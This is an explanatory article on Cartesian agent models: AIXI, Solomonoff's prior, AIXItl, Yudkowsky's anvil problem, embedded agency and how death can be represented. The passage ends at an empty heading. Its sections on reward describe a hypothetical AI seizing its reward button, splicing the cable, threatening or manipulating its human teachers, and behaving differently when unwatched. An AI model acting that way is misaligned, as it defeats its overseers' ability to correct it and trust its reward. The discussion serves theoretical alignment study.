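# Cartesian agent models: AIXI, the anvil problem and agents embedded in their world

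## The agent, the world and the channels between them

A Cartesian agent model is a mathematical description of a decision-maker that is separate from the world it acts on. The agent sends actions to the world through one channel, and the world sends back observations through another, usually with a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. Much of the theory of ideal agents uses this structure, as does the standard set-up of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. The modelled world does not include the agent's memory, its code or the hardware that runs the code. A real robot's memory, however, is a physical chip that a hammer or the robot's own arm can damage. An agent whose memory, code or computation is part of the world it acts in is called an embedded agent, and much of the interest of Cartesian models lies in finding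 out which of their results still hold for embedded agents.

The best-studied Cartesian agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in a 2000 report, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. AIXI is a formula for what a perfectly rational learner would do if it had unlimited computing power and knew nothing in advance about its surroundings except that a computer could simulate them. Nobody can build such an agent, but the formula remains a reference point. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, describe it as the best-understood formal limit of machine intelligence. They concede that the theory has arguably not been a main driver of modern AI, and they list the agent's separation from its world among the theory's shortcomings.

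### Actions, percepts and histories

The agent and the environment interact in cycles. In cycle k the agent picks an action aₖ from a finite list, and the environment returns a percept eₖ. The percept has two parts, an observation oₖ (a camera image, say, or a board position) and a reward rₖ, typically a number between 0 and 1. The history before cycle k is the string a₁e₁a₂e₂…aₖ₋₁eₖ₋₁. A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every possible history. An environment, written μ, gives the probability of each possible next percept for every history and every action that might follow it.

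Legg and Hutter (2007) illustrate this in *Universal Intelligence* with a guessing game. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses how many heads will show. A right guess wins both coins. The actions are 0, 1 and 2, the observation is the number of heads, and the reward is one dollar or nothing. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so the best policy is to always guess 1. With heavily biased coins, 0 or 2 may be a better guess, so a good policy is to count past results and change the guess when they favour a different number.

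Keeping the whole history makes the framework broader than the Markov decision processes used in most reinforcement learning, where the next percept depends only on the current state and action. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, lets it depend on everything since the first cycle, so an action can have consequences a thousand cycles later and the rules of the world can change along the way. But no complete history ever occurs twice, so an agent cannot learn by visiting the same state repeatedly and averaging the results.

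Hutter represents the agent and its environment as two Turing machines, mathematical models of a computer in which a head reads and writes symbols on tapes. The agent's machine, p, writes its action on a tape that the environment's machine, q, can read. Then q writes a percept on a tape that p can read. Each machine also has a work tape for its own calculations, and Hutter stipulates that these tapes are "mutually inaccessible". This stipulation contains the Cartesian assumption, because it means that q can affect p's calculations only through percepts.

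The model so far is symmetrical, so the labels "agent" and "environment" could be swapped without changing anything. Reward breaks the symmetry. Hutter adds it for the practical reason that people will be on the environment's side of the tapes, and they want to tell the agent what counts as good rather than have the agent tell them.

### Weighting every possible world

The agent could calculate good choices if it knew μ, but it does not, so it needs a starting probability for each environment it might be in. The old advice, Occam's razor, is to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Legg and Hutter give the example of the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 from an intelligence test, which nearly everyone continues with 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also yields 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and its next value is 58. The data do not rule out 58, but we reject it because the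 formula is much more complicated than the rule that gives 10.

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff made this preference exact. He took a hypothesis to be a computer program and measured its complexity by its length in bits. Imagine feeding a universal Turing machine, one that can run any program, with the results of coin flips. The chance that the flips spell out one particular program of length ℓ is 2^(−ℓ), since each further bit halves it. Solomonoff's prior for a string x adds up these chances over all the programs whose output begins with x:

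ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summing over every program p whose output starts with x.

Short programs dominate the sum, but longer ones also have some weight, so no computable pattern starts with zero weight. When a new symbol arrives, the agent learns by discarding every program that printed something else. The remaining programs keep their relative weights.

This method predicts very well. Its error at each step can be measured as (1 − p)², where p is the probability that ξ gave to the symbol that actually came next. Hutter shows that these errors, summed over an infinite sequence, total at most ½ · ln 2 · K, where K is the length of the shortest program that prints the sequence (its Kolmogorov complexity). If that program is 100 bits long, the bound is about 35. Each step at which ξ gave the right symbol a probability below ½ adds more than ¼ to the total, so there can be at most 138 such steps.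 A similar bound, with an added constant, holds for data drawn at random from any computable distribution.

To get from prediction to action, Hutter lets the programs read. An environment program q takes the actions a₁…aₖ as input and prints the percepts e₁…eₖ, and its weight is again 2^(−ℓ(q)). The set of all environments that get some weight in this way is AIXI's hypothesis class. (Some programs stop printing at some point, so the probabilities of the next percept can add up to less than 1, a gap that bears on how such an agent could represent its own death.)

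### The AIXI rule

In cycle k, with the history so far given, AIXI's action is

aₖ = arg max_{aₖ} Σ_{eₖ} max_{aₖ₊₁} Σ_{eₖ₊₁} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{eₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) · Σ_{q : q(a₁…aₘ) = e₁…eₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q))

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that reproduce every percept received so far and would print the future percepts eₖ…eₘ if the agent took the future actions aₖ…aₘ. The bracket before it is the total reward along that future, where m is the last cycle the agent cares about, its horizon. Each remaining Σ averages over what the environment may do next, and each max picks the agent's best reply. They alternate because the agent sees each percept before choosing its next action. Computer scientists call this alternation expectimax. The "arg max" at the front returns the action that achieves the best total. A long horizon matters in games such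 as chess, where a player that maximised only its next reward would play terribly because the reward for winning comes at the end.

AIXI always considers infinitely many programs, but suppose for simplicity that only two remain, one 3 bits long and the other 5. Their raw weights are 1/8 and 1/32, which normalize to 0.8 and 0.2. Action A yields a reward of 0.6 if the 3-bit program is right and 0 if the 5-bit program is right. Action B yields 0.5 and 1, respectively. With one cycle left, A's expected reward is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.48, and B's is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.60. The agent picks B, although A is the better action under the program that is four times as likely.

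Suppose there is also an action C that gives a reward of 0.65 under both programs. With one cycle left, the agent chooses C, because B's expected reward is only 0.60. With two cycles left, taking C twice gives 1.30, but C teaches the agent nothing, since both programs print the same reward. Taking B first reveals which program is right. If the reward is 0.5, only the 3-bit program remains, and the best next action is C. If the reward is 1, only the 5-bit program remains, and the best next action is B again. The expected total is 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.65) + 0.2 × (1 + 1) = 1.32, so the agent tries B first. This exploration follows from the alternation of max and Σ, without a separate exploration bonus.

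AIXI has weaker guarantees than the predictor. Hutter proves that it is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. He also shows that no universal agent, including AIXI, can in general eventually match the average reward of an agent that knew the true environment from the start. A predictor can recover from an error at the next symbol, but an agent may take an early action whose effects are irreversible.

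The same ingredients give a definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter score a policy by its expected total reward in every computable environment, with simple environments counting for more:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π)

Here V(μ, π) is the reward that π can expect in μ, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ, and the sum runs over environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because it does well in a single complicated environment and fails nearly everywhere else. AIXI marks the upper end of the scale, as Genewein and colleagues note. The score depends only on the agent's policy. Legg and Hutter put no limits on the agent's inner workings, and π might even be "a human pushing buttons on a keyboard". Two machines that compute the same policy get the same score even if one is physically more fragile, because no environment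 in the sum can change π.

### Why nobody can run it, and AIXItl

Evaluating the last sum in the rule requires knowing which programs print the percepts in question. Some programs run for ever without printing their next symbol, and no general method can distinguish these from programs that are merely slow. This is the halting problem, and it makes the exact weights impossible to compute. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that, for AIXI with an infinite horizon and Hutter's original value function, there isn't even a procedure that keeps revising its answer and eventually settles on the right one. One obstacle is that if two actions have exactly the same value, either will do, but no finite calculation can establish that the tie is exact. The other is that the original value function conditions on the agent's surviving for ever. Leike and Hutter avoid both obstacles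 by calculating values recursively and accepting any action within a small margin ε of the best, and a procedure that eventually settles on an answer does exist for that version.

Hutter's own answer was AIXItl, a variant that limits computing time per cycle to t and program length to l. It searches through candidate policies, each a program that outputs an action and an estimate of its own expected reward. Because a program could otherwise be chosen by inflating its estimate, AIXItl admits only programs for which it finds a formal proof, below a certain length, that the estimate is never too high. In every cycle it runs all the admitted programs and takes the action with the highest estimate. Measured by these provable estimates, AIXItl does at least as well as any program within the limits that has such a proof, but it excludes good programs that have no short enough proof.

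The computation time per cycle is of the order of 2^l · t. With l = 100, that is over 10³⁰ times the running time of a single candidate, not counting the search for proofs, which usually takes far longer. The total is still finite, so a large enough physical computer could run AIXItl. But this would not bring the agent into the world, because the limits t and l only cap the amount of calculation, which still takes place on a work tape that no environment program can access.

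### What the programs leave out

The earlier 3-bit and 5-bit programs only take in actions and print percepts. They do not contain the policy, so action A yields 0.6 under the 3-bit program whatever rule led to the choice of A. They also omit the stored history, which the formula takes as given and free of error, and the machine that computes 0.48 and 0.60 and compares them. In the model, this machine draws no power, and the world does not change while it computes. The register in which the reward arrives is also missing from the programs, and the number a program prints enters the agent's sum unchanged.

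In this model, the agent is outside the world in the sense that the environment can never change its policy π, the function that turns the history into an action. When the agent acts in an environment ν, the probability of any history is a product with two factors for each cycle, π(aᵢ | history so far) and ν(eᵢ | history so far, aᵢ). The π factors do not depend on ν, so an environment can influence the agent's next action only by changing the percepts in the history.

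This describes the calculation, not where anything is located. A long enough program could simulate a laboratory containing a robot with a processor inside it, but events in that simulated processor would leave π unchanged. If the processor caught fire, the fire would affect AIXI's calculation only by changing the percepts that the program prints afterwards.

The name "Cartesian" comes from René Descartes, who held that the mind is a substance distinct from matter but still moves the body and receives sensations from it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call the original AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" and repeat a common comparison with a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons. Nothing in the game can rewrite the player's mind, and the player has no reason to suspect that the game is simulating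 him.

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) name this player Alexei. He must be larger than any game he might be playing, because he has to hold all of them in his head. Likewise, AIXI requires more computation than any environment in its hypothesis class, so the class does not include AIXI itself. They contrast Alexei with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to improve. She is smaller than that world and made of the same stuff, so unlike Alexei, she cannot treat herself as an unchanging atom.

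In one respect, the comparison makes AIXI look better than it is. A human player also has a body in a room and knows that someone could trip over the console's power cable, whereas AIXI's calculation contains only the game.

### Before and after the signal enters

In Legg and Hutter's framework, reward is part of the percept, so the environment produces it, along with everything that leads up to it. The standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), draws the boundary in the same place. Its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the general rule that whatever the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to the environment. A robot's motors and sensors are therefore part of the environment, and so are an animal's muscles. The computation of reward is an awkward case, since a physical learner presumably carries it out inside its own body. Sutton and Barto still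 place it in the environment, because the reward defines the agent's task and so must be beyond the agent's power to change at will. The boundary marks "the limit of the agent's absolute control, not of its knowledge". An agent may know exactly how its rewards are produced and still find them hard to get, just as someone may understand a Rubik's cube and be unable to solve it.

The word "arbitrarily" matters because the rule only forbids the agent from setting its reward directly to any value. The agent can still influence reward through its actions, which is the purpose of acting, and the rule doesn't distinguish honest ways of doing so from dishonest ones. The rule is also a convention for setting up problems, so it doesn't physically protect the reward signal. If a robot could write any number it liked into its own reward register, the textbook's rule would count the register as part of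 the agent, and there would be no task left.

Suppose a supervisor in the next room presses a button whenever a robot has done well, and a cable carries a 1 to the robot. An environment program can model the supervisor, the button and the cable. If the programs with the most weight output a reward of 1 whenever anything presses the button, then a plan to seize the button has a high expected reward, and AIXI chooses it unless another plan has a higher one.

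Hutter wrote in 2003 that sufficiently intelligent agents might raise their rewards by manipulating or threatening their human teachers, and that where there are no humans to manipulate, AIXI might hack directly into its reward feedback. He thought AIXI would probably not hack its rewards where they serve survival, because hacking would do little for its long-term survival, and he compared this to most people's avoidance of hard drugs. This argument seems weak, because AIXI maximises the sum of its rewards, and survival matters only insofar as the rewards stop without it. If a robot can take over its reward signal and also keep itself running, nothing in the formula stops it from doing so.

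All of these moves change the signal before it enters the agent, so the formula can represent them and AIXI can plan them. But the formula has no term for changes made after the signal enters. If the robot's arm could reach its own memory chip and turn yesterday's stored 0 into a 1, the formula could not represent that event. It keeps only the programs that reproduce the percepts as they arrived, and no program can change a percept it has already printed.

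| What the robot does | Where the change falls | How AIXI's calculation represents it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threatens the supervisor | Before the signal enters | An action, then higher rewards |
| Splices the cable so that it always carries a 1 | Before the signal enters | An action, then higher rewards |
| Changes a stored reward from 0 to 1 | After the signal has entered | Not at all: the history stands as received |
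| Rewrites the code that picks the best action | After the signal has entered | Not at all: later actions still come from the same rule |

The distinction is subtler near the register than the table suggests. A program prints symbols but contains no register. If the robot jams the register so that every later reading is 1, AIXI can still learn the result, because some program prints a reward of 1 from that action onwards. That program predicts correctly even though it gets the physics wrong. AIXI can't learn even this much about tampering with a number it has already read and stored, because programs print only percepts, and an altered memory changes the agent's next action without first changing a percept.

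## The anvil problem: why AIXI might destroy its own computer

AIXI's formula has no term for the destruction of the computer it runs on, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a machine built on the formula would sooner or later destroy its own computer. He seems to have said so first in a comment under the essay *Qualitatively Confused*, which was online by mid-March 2008. *Anvil Problem*, an entry in the Alignment Forum's wiki, quotes his claim that AIXI and AIXItl would both eventually "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what happens". He reasoned that neither agent can represent an outside event changing its own computation.

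The comment was brief. Written out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. AIXI compares actions by adding up the rewards that its environment programs print in response. These programs do not contain the rule that chooses the actions.
2. For every future cycle, the formula therefore fills in the best available action, whatever has happened to the computer in the meantime.
3. Another percept has followed every percept so far. The shortest programs that reproduce this history keep printing after the anvil lands, because a rule for stopping takes extra bits and nothing in the history calls for one.
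4. AIXI therefore gives a high probability to futures in which it drops the anvil and goes on collecting rewards.
5. Some programs that fit the history print a higher reward after the anvil falls. If this prospect outweighs the small chance that the percepts stop, AIXI drops the anvil.
6. The computer is a physical object, and the anvil destroys it.

Steps 1 and 2 follow from AIXI's definition, and nobody disputes step 6. Steps 3 and 5 are guesses about which programs are short and how the rewards compare, and most of the disagreement is about them.

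### Ten extra bits

Suppose a robot running AIXI expects 100 units of reward over the rest of its working life, and an anvil is on the bench. Two programs fit the robot's history. One keeps printing percepts and rewards whatever happens. The other is identical except for a clause, "no input after the anvil", which takes 10 bits to write. Each bit halves a program's weight, so the program with the clause has a probability of 1 in 1,025, or about 0.001. Suppose also that AIXI values dropping the anvil on its own casing as an experiment at 1 unit, because earlier experiments with heavy objects led to reward.

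If the robot leaves the anvil alone, it expects 100 units. If it drops the anvil, it expects 101 units with probability 0.999 and nothing with probability 0.001, an average of about 100.9. The risk of death lowers the expected reward by about 0.1 units, but the experiment raises it by nearly 1, so AIXI drops the anvil.

The result is sensitive to these invented numbers. With a 6-bit clause, the probability of death rises to about 1.5%, the expected total falls to 99.4, and the robot leaves the anvil alone. It also leaves the anvil alone with the 10-bit clause if it expects more than 1,024 units of future reward instead of 100. Even an improbable hypothesis can deter an agent that expects enough future reward. Yudkowsky's claim that AIXI *will* drop the anvil is therefore stronger than the argument supports. However, each further bit in the clause doubles the future reward needed to deter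 the agent, and nothing guarantees that the clause is short.

The 1-unit bonus is also an assumption. AIXI explores only for the sake of expected reward, and if one program outputs a bonus after the anvil falls, another of similar length usually outputs a penalty. AIXI would therefore expect the bonus only if something in its history favoured it.

But the most important assumption is that predicting death requires the extra clause. Suppose the best program instead simulates the whole room, including the robot's camera, cable and computer, and prints whatever arrives at the end of the simulated cable. When the simulated anvil crushes the simulated computer, nothing more arrives. Now predicting survival requires the extra clause, something like "after the crash, restore the signal". If this clause takes 10 bits, dropping the anvil has an expected reward of about 0.1, and AIXI won't drop it.

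The anvil argument depends on which of these programs would be shorter after a long and varied history. *The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) makes the fullest case for the argument. Rob Bensinger claims that for every program that treats the agent as physical, a simpler one reproduces the same past and then departs from physics. Cyan, a reader of the post, asked him why he was so convinced that the mistaken view takes fewer bits.

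The question seems a good one, because a program that simulates the room correctly for years and then breaks its own physics needs instructions for the break. A defender of Bensinger can reply that replacing a halt instruction that has never run with a move to some other state gives a slightly shorter program with the same past. This is true, but it may save only a few bits, and in the example a saving of 6 bits is not enough to get the anvil dropped. However, there are many ways to continue instead of halting, and the weights of the resulting programs add up. Nobody in the debate proved a bound in either direction.

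### Immortalism, preference solipsism and self-improvement

Bensinger treats the anvil as one symptom of a wider fault. He charges AIXI with immortalism, preference solipsism and a lack of self-improvement.

Immortalism is the failure to expect that experience can end. *The Problem with AIXI* is a dialogue between Rob, who speaks for Bensinger and Yudkowsky, and Xia, an invented defender of AIXI. When Xia asks what AIXI would expect to see after the anvil strikes, Rob replies that it depends on what AIXI has observed so far. An agent that has only ever seen a laboratory will probably expect to keep seeing one. An agent that has studied its camera might expect a clearer view once the lens is gone. It might even expect to lift heavier objects without its clumsy body. Rob compares such an agent to people who accept that partial brain damage impairs the mind but think that total destruction of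 the brain frees it.

AIXI can represent an end to its percepts, because its hypothesis class includes programs that stop printing. The charge that it cannot is too strong if taken literally. But AIXI may have no reason to expect its percepts to end when its computer is destroyed.

Preference solipsism means caring only about one's own inputs. Wei Dai had raised this with Hutter twelve years earlier in a mailing list post, *Re: decision theory papers* (Dai, 2002). He pointed out that the model puts the agent's real goals inside the environment, which has to evaluate the agent's actions and reward it accordingly. Unless the evaluating part is as intelligent as the agent, the agent will find ways to get rewards without achieving anything, which Dai compared to drug abuse. He also noted that people care about things they will never see, such as events after their own deaths, which is why a parent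 might buy life insurance. AIXI could not value the insurance for its own sake, because it maximizes only the sum of rewards it receives. Dai suggested defining goals over the internal state of the environment, although he thought this would be very difficult.

An agent could have accurate beliefs about death and still be a solipsist in this sense. By its own standard, seizing its reward channel is not a mistake, but dropping the anvil is, because it loses reward that it wanted.

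The criticism about self-improvement concerns hardware. A robot of the AIXI type can learn that its arm stops when the battery is empty, but its formula gives it no way to infer that its planning will stop too, or that a faster processor would improve its planning. A faster chip would not help AIXI itself, because its definition already assumes perfect calculation, so the criticism applies to AIXItl and other approximations. Bensinger adds that if an immortal AIXI outside the world were designing robots to work inside it, it would soon learn not to build Cartesian ones.

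An agent's own computation can also be dangerous. Emmy, the embedded agent in *Embedded Agency*, may start other optimizers as subroutines while she searches for a good plan, and these can cause trouble if they become powerful and pursue goals that differ from hers. She has at least a chance of noticing, because she can think about herself as she thinks about other things. AIXI could not notice such a problem, because its model does not include its own computation.

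### Xia's repairs

Xia first suggests that AIXI only needs data about itself. Its designers could add a scanner that reports the states of its transistors in each observation. Rob grants that AIXI would learn to predict the readings, but it would still calculate its later actions from the history as received. It would therefore be certain that the transistors play no part in its thinking, and it would have no reason to think that a damaged memory chip could make it forget anything.

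Another repair uses the reward channel, by giving the supervisor a punishment button as well as a reward button. Punishing the robot after the anvil has landed is too late, as Rob remarks in *The Problem with AIXI*, so the supervisor could lower the reward a little whenever the robot begins to lift an anvil or walks towards the rim of a volcano. This should work for a robot that doesn't need to go near cliffs. But a robot that rescues mountain climbers has to work at the edge, where a single wrong movement is fatal and comes without warning.

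Xia then proposes training the robot for a long time in a controlled environment, where its teachers would make many small, barely safe changes to its hardware, such as holding a magnet to a fuse so that the robot could see its right arm slow down. After enough of these lessons, the robot would have an accurate model of its own hardware. Rob answers in *The Problem with AIXI* that the robot learns what its teachers *think* is deadly. If it meets an unusual danger that they would overlook, it will correctly predict that nobody will press the punishment button, and it will go ahead.

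The punishments the agent learns to fear are also small and brief, so its fear may not outweigh the hypothesis that a large reward lies at the bottom of the cliff. Xia suggests giving the agent increasingly severe punishments so that it learns to expect an enormous one. But to match the loss from death, the expected punishment would need to be about as large as all the reward the agent could still earn, and fear of it might then dominate everything the agent does.

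Rob's last objection to the education is the most awkward. The robot can notice that hands approach the button just before each punishment, which gives it good reason to suspect that cliffs are harmless when nobody is watching. If it gets the chance to test this, it will find that no punishment comes, but the fall can still destroy it.

This seems a serious problem for any training that relies on a supervisor, but less so for dangers that the robot can generalise about. "Damage to this body lowers reward" is a shorter rule than one that lists fire, lava and acid but exempts anvils, and Solomonoff's prior gives shorter rules more weight. In the longer version of the dialogue, Xia similarly says that an agent shown eight deadly things will predict the ninth pretty well.

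Xia also proposes changing the hypothesis class. Percepts could use three symbols, 0, 1 and 2, with 2 meaning DEATH, and the designers could delete every program that prints anything else after a 2. Programs that halt could also represent death. Rob repeats the objection behind the ten-bit clause: after a history of 0s and 1s, a program that suddenly prints 2 for ever is longer than some program that carries on with 0s and 1s. Xia answers that after the sequence 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, a good guess is 2 and then 0 for ever, so an agent can expect an endless blank that it has never observed. Rob concedes this case but says that the robot's experiences before a cliff jump would form a long and complicated record, unlike a countdown, in which every run of 0s and every punishment had ended.

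The concession still seems important because it means the obstacle is the evidence in a given history, and a history can include batteries that run down and machines that wear out.

The remaining repairs are weaker. Xia suggests treating the end of AIXI's horizon as death, but an accident can destroy the robot long before that. Deleting every program that outputs reward after signs of imminent death would help, but someone would have to list in advance all the camera images that precede a death. Xia also proposes starting AIXI in a simulated hell, so that it fears returning there if its body is destroyed. Rob expects this false belief to spread to AIXI's other beliefs. If it doesn't, he says, AIXI's other tests will eventually undermine the belief.

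After running out of fixes to propose, Xia appeals to AIXI's generality. Xia argues that any better agent Bensinger's side could build would presumably be a computer program, so AIXI's hypothesis class already includes it, and AIXI will come to rely on it if it predicts better. Rob replies that AIXI gives a program more weight only for predicting percepts, and asks what percepts could favor the program that is right about self-modification.

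Solomonoff's method may also learn too late to protect a robot. Its error bound still allows up to 138 bad predictions on a pattern with a 100-bit program. Any one of these could be fatal if it led the robot to drop an anvil on its own computer, whereas a system that only makes predictions can keep learning after each error.

### Mistakes that any learner can make

Hutter doesn't expect the anvil problem to matter in practice. In conversation, he has argued that an agent will form a model of its body by watching itself act. Someone writing a note sees their hand move the pen and the words appear, and a robot with a camera would likewise see its arm move after each command. He has also pointed out that people historically mostly got along fine while believing in an immaterial soul.

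People who believed in immaterial souls still protected their bodies, but perhaps for reasons unrelated to their theories of the mind. A child who touches a stove feels pain whatever she believes about souls. People who cannot feel pain injure themselves badly, sometimes by showing off or by walking on a damaged foot until it turns septic. This is evidence that pain is much of what keeps people from harming themselves, and a designer could give an AIXI robot something similar by fitting its casing with sensors that lower the reward under pressure or heat. The robot would not need a definition of "my body", since the designer would choose where the sensors go.

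Bensinger argued that there must be some way to do better than AIXI, because humans don't drop anvils on their own heads. Cyan replied that without precautions and constant watching, exactly that kind of mistake would have maimed or killed Cyan's own children long ago. Bensinger agreed that thinking of oneself as physical may be necessary but not sufficient, and that an agent also needs large and representative data. He added that his criticism is "very wrong" if AIXI starts without a conception of death but eventually arrives at one.

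Several critics of Bensinger went further and denied that the anvil problem has much to do with Cartesian agents. Suppose a robot faces two identical doors. Behind one it will receive a reward of 1 every cycle forever, and behind the other is a pit it can never leave. Nothing in its history indicates which door is which. An agent that models every transistor in its own processor will fall into the pit half the time, just like AIXI. Such environments are called non-ergodic, which here means that some actions cut the agent off from states it could previously reach. Trial and error is dangerous in them for every learner, and the only protection is prior knowledge from evolution, a designer or a teacher.

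One of three AIXI researchers who commented anonymously on Bensinger's drafts likewise said that any learner, human or not, might not know that dropping the anvil is bad before trying it. A commenter on *failures of an embodied aixi* applied the point to self-modification, arguing that AIXItl would quickly replace itself with a useless successor if someone connected its output to its own source code, but that any agent that began without detailed information about its surroundings would do the same.

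Known theorems are consistent with this reply, but they don't help AIXI's defenders. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) explains that AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it doesn't take. A robot that never drops anything heavy may therefore never correct a false belief about anvils. The robot is safe if that belief is too pessimistic, but if it is too optimistic, the robot may find out only by testing it. The anonymous researcher thought this limitation could be useful, because AIXI explores no more than its expected rewards justify, so a supervisor who punishes it early might leave it with a cautious view of the world that it never tests.

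The irreversibility reply therefore works against the simple anvil story, because an embedded agent as ignorant as the Cartesian one could also drop an anvil on itself by mistake. To show that the Cartesian agent is worse off, Bensinger needs a case in which both agents have the same evidence but only the embedded agent can use it.

### The same evidence, used differently

People install carbon monoxide alarms even though they can't see or smell the gas and most have never been near a dangerous dose. They do so because other people have died of it and they take themselves to be similar. Rob's best argument in the dialogue is that AIXI cannot reason in this way. It can model human brains and predict what a drug does to them, but it doesn't count itself among the things it can model, because no program in its hypothesis class computes AIXI. Even two identical AIXI machines could not draw direct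 conclusions about themselves from watching each other.

A reader called matheist tried to solve this problem by proposing a room with mirrors and several AIXItl machines, each reading the others' observations and rewards through a cable. After some years, the shortest program that accounts for all these streams might be one that computes them all by the same physics. If an anvil then fell on one machine, the rest would read garbage from its cable, and a survivor could conclude that an anvil would turn its own stream into garbage too. Another reader, cromulented, had already objected to a simpler version of the proposal, arguing that the destruction of a twin does not end the survivor's inputs and is just one more percept. That is true, but people, too, have only ever seen others die. The argument depends on whether the common explanation is shorter than one that makes an exception for the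 observer, and here it is, because the exception takes extra bits.

Itaibn0, also commenting on Bensinger's post, suggested a simpler case. A single AIXI agent runs on several machines in different cities, which share all their data. Whenever someone destroys one of the machines, the agent can no longer see or act in that city. After this has happened nine times, the rule that destroying a machine ends the agent's sight and action in its city is shorter than the same rule with an exemption for the last machine. One objection was that the agent wouldn't care about losing sight of a city as such, but it would notice that it collects less reward where it cannot act, which should be reason enough to protect the machines. *Can AIXI be trained to do anything a human can?* argues more generally that an AIXI-type agent cannot identify the computer running its code as "me", but can learn to defend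 itself where damage to it shows up as something bad happening in the world.

With the right history, AIXI could probably learn to avoid anvils, so the charge of immortalism is much weaker. AIXI still differs from an embedded agent at step 2 of the argument. In the twin and city cases, it learns which percepts follow when a machine breaks, but it still plans as if the same perfect rule will choose all its later actions. An embedded agent could consider the hypothesis "after an hour next to this magnet, I will still be running but will choose badly". AIXI has no direct way to express this, or the hypothesis that an upgrade would make it choose better, although a modified version can treat altered actions as part of the environment. Death is easier to handle because the agent has no later choices to predict.

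A very good physical model can create the opposite problem. *AIXI and Existential Despair* argues that a physical approximation of AIXI is likely to come to doubt that its decisions have any effect, and then to behave erratically. Suppose the best program simulates the robot's computer so well that it computes the robot's actions itself. It then ignores the actions on its input tape and prints the same reward whichever action the robot is considering. Even if this program has 99.9% of the weight, it adds the same amount to the value of every action, so the choice depends on the remaining 0.1%, which may consist of strange programs that happen to connect actions with rewards. This can't happen to AIXI proper, because no program can compute AIXI's actions, but it can happen to an approximation that runs on a real computer.

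### Bridge hypotheses and naturalized induction

Bensinger traces all these difficulties to a missing kind of belief. A bridge hypothesis is a claim about how an agent's experiences correspond to physical events, for example "what I see is the content of register 7 in the machine on the bench". AIXI has a single bridge rule, which it can never revise. The rule is that its percept in each cycle is whatever the environment program prints. If a program prints a 4, AIXI has no hypotheses about which bits in the simulated world, if any, make up its own experience of the 4. Bensinger proposes naturalized induction, which looks for the simplest lawful world in which the agent's data are likely to arise, together with a simple bridge from that world to the data.

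One can make this concrete by giving a world w and a bridge b the joint weight 2^(−(ℓ(w) + ℓ(b))), where ℓ is again length in bits. Suppose the laboratory takes 5,000 bits to describe and the bridge to register 7 takes 20. A bridge that switches from register 7 to some other source of images when an anvil destroys the register might take 30. The laboratory paired with this longer bridge then has about a thousandth of the weight it has with the shorter one, so the agent expects its experience to end with the register, without needing a special rule about death.

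AIXI can get the same result, though. A program that simulates the laboratory and prints the content of register 7 also takes about 5,020 bits, and one that switches to another source takes about 5,030. One reader pointed out that the bridge can be part of the program when the task is to predict percepts. In an exchange with Cyan, Bensinger said the difference was instead that a naturalized agent can have hypotheses about worlds that do not include it, whereas a halting program in AIXI's class amounts to a prediction that everything comes to an end. Cyan answered that AIXI's programs can model an entire universe, including states of it without the agent.

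Cyan seems to be right about what the programs can contain, but AIXI's formula uses only their output. A program may simulate the laboratory for a century after the robot's destruction, but that part of the simulation won't affect any of AIXI's decisions. To take it into account, AIXI would need a different goal as well as a different prior.

Explicit bridges would also help when the agent's connection to the world changes. If engineers weld a second camera to the robot, an agent with bridge hypotheses can consider whether register 9 now carries some of its observations too. AIXI's definition fixes the format of its percepts, so designers would have to reserve room for the new camera in advance. Some commenters doubted that even this requires bridge hypotheses. They preferred an agent with built-in preferences about the world, which searches its models for every process whose behaviour depends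 logically on its decision. Yudkowsky thought this approach might solve part of the problem, but not how to choose a prior over worlds or handle new sensors.

At the end of the dialogue, Xia complains that "let's be more naturalistic" is a bumper sticker and not an algorithm. Xia says nobody has shown that simple worlds plus simple bridges lead to better results, and the proposal may have worse flaws that are hard to see while it is informal. Rob calls this a completely reasonable worry but says it doesn't make AIXI any less flawed.

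## How a Cartesian agent can represent its own death and damage

AIXI's environment programs contain no agent that could die, but some of them stop printing, and this gives the formula a way to express death. Suppose a robot is considering an action. Programs with 97% of the remaining weight would print another percept after it, and programs with the other 3% would print nothing more. The probabilities of all the possible next percepts then add up to 0.97. A probability assignment that may fall short of 1 in this way is a semimeasure, and the missing 0.03 is the semimeasure loss. For an environment ν, a history h and an action a, the loss is

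L(h, a) = 1 − Σₑ ν(e | h, a),

where the sum runs over every percept e that could come next.

The halting problem makes it impossible to identify all the stopping programs and remove them from the hypothesis class in advance. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proposed interpreting the loss as the agent's estimate of the chance that it is about to die. A policy needs a history that ends in a percept to produce an action, so if no percept arrives, the agent never acts again. The definition is very general, because for any assignment of death probabilities to histories, some semimeasure has exactly those losses.

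### Death as a state with zero reward

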